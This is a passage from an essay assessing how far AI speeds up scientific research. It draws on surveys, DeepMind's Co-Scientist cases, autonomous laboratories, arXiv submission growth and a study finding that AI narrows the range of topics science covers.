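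Seven hours is roughly a sixth of a working week, so even researchers who put all of it back into research would raise their output by only about a fifth. Almost nine in ten of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying what the AI produced, and nearly half spend more than a quarter.

Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also relies on scientists' impressions, and METR's trials with programmers showed how wrong people can be about the time AI saves them.

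A backlog has some value if it contains better ideas than the laboratory would otherwise have tested. The study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though its co-leader Mihai Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. He hopes AI can help rank them, but ranking them means weighing an easy, minor experiment against a risky one that could matter much more. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

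Google DeepMind describes two cases in which its Co-Scientist system seems to have chosen well. In one, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem in 2024, and within two days it ranked the team's unpublished explanation first out of five. An early hint could have saved years, but somebody would still have had to do the experiments to confirm it.

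The second case included new experiments. Gary Peltz at Stanford picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's did. The sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and the picks were random, there would be a 30 per cent chance that Co-Scientist had picked both. Both cases also come from the company that makes the system, which had a strong incentive to select successes.

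### Laboratories that run overnight

If experiments are the bottleneck, robots that run around the clock could help remove it. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, bakes them and analyses the results without people present. An AI agent uses each result to propose the next experiment. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab repeats this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

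*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes another robotic laboratory, which searched for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. Robots made metal alloys and tested 30 at a time in two hours, while a machine-learning model that scientists could inspect and edit helped choose what to try. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 by conventional methods. That twelvefold speed-up is close to what Amodei expects for biology, but it depends on the 60-week estimate, and people supplied part of the judgement.

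Faster experiments don't guarantee correct conclusions. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that the result now counts as making a set of target compounds rather than as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

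The machines also stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The A-Lab then alerts a graduate student, who may try to fix the problem from bed. Even if each robot movement succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a night's work of 500 movements has only a 61 per cent chance of finishing without a failure.

Many laboratory robots follow fixed instructions that rely on every object being in exactly the right place. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) let people take over a robotic arm remotely, using a 3D mouse and a camera. They tested this on three simulated faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. The dropped vial was the hardest because the operator had to tilt the arm to pick it up. With remote control, people don't have to walk to the laboratory,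 but they still have to attend to the fault, so a thousand such laboratories would need many people on call.

Automated laboratories are also expensive, and they suit some experiments much better than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Peter Hall that they mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry and that experiments with animals are much harder to automate.

### More papers, narrower topics

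Writing papers has become much faster than testing ideas. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

Volunteers screen these papers, and they couldn't keep up. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had been receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope", and that a fairly small share of authors took up a disproportionate amount of the volunteers' time. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

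The cap may also hold back good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of published science to volunteers' time, when a researcher with AI agents can now get from a question to a result in days. Both complaints could be justified, since a limit on numbers restricts productive and careless scientists alike. The figures show that AI has made papers easier to write, but they don't measure how much more scientists have discovered.

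A broader study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. However, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together. Batches of AI papers spread over 4.63 per cent less of this space than batches of other papers. Scientists' engagement with one another's work was also 22 per cent lower in AI research.

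*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that these are associations, so they don't prove AI caused the differences. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, although the gap in output remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. The narrowing is also small, and a field that publishes many more papers could still cover more ground in total. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, and the results for language models are preliminary.

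The most likely cause of the narrowing is the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, and that a topic's funding and original impact made almost no difference. Computer science has also become more concentrated since the Transformer. If this pattern continues, AI will speed up work on well-measured questions first and may draw scientists away from those that lack data.

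### Where the argument fits now

Line 5 already holds for much of mathematics and for parts of computer science where a program can check the answer. It holds partly for chemistry and materials science, where robots can make and test many samples but people still repair the machines and check the conclusions. In biology, AI can shorten the search for ideas, but experiments on living things take up much of the remaining time. Line 5 holds least for medicine, because the decisive test takes years and involves people.

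Better AI could move these boundaries by improving the tests. Robots that recover from their own mistakes would keep laboratories running, and more accurate cell models would let researchers reject bad drugs before human trials. One good measurement could greatly speed up ageing research, where a trial of a life-extending drug takes decades if researchers have to wait for people to die. Amodei therefore wants a biological marker of ageing that would respond within months and that a drug couldn't improve without also slowing ageing. AI could search for candidates in stored blood samples from people whose lifespans researchers already know, but only long trials could confirm that changing the marker changes how long people live.
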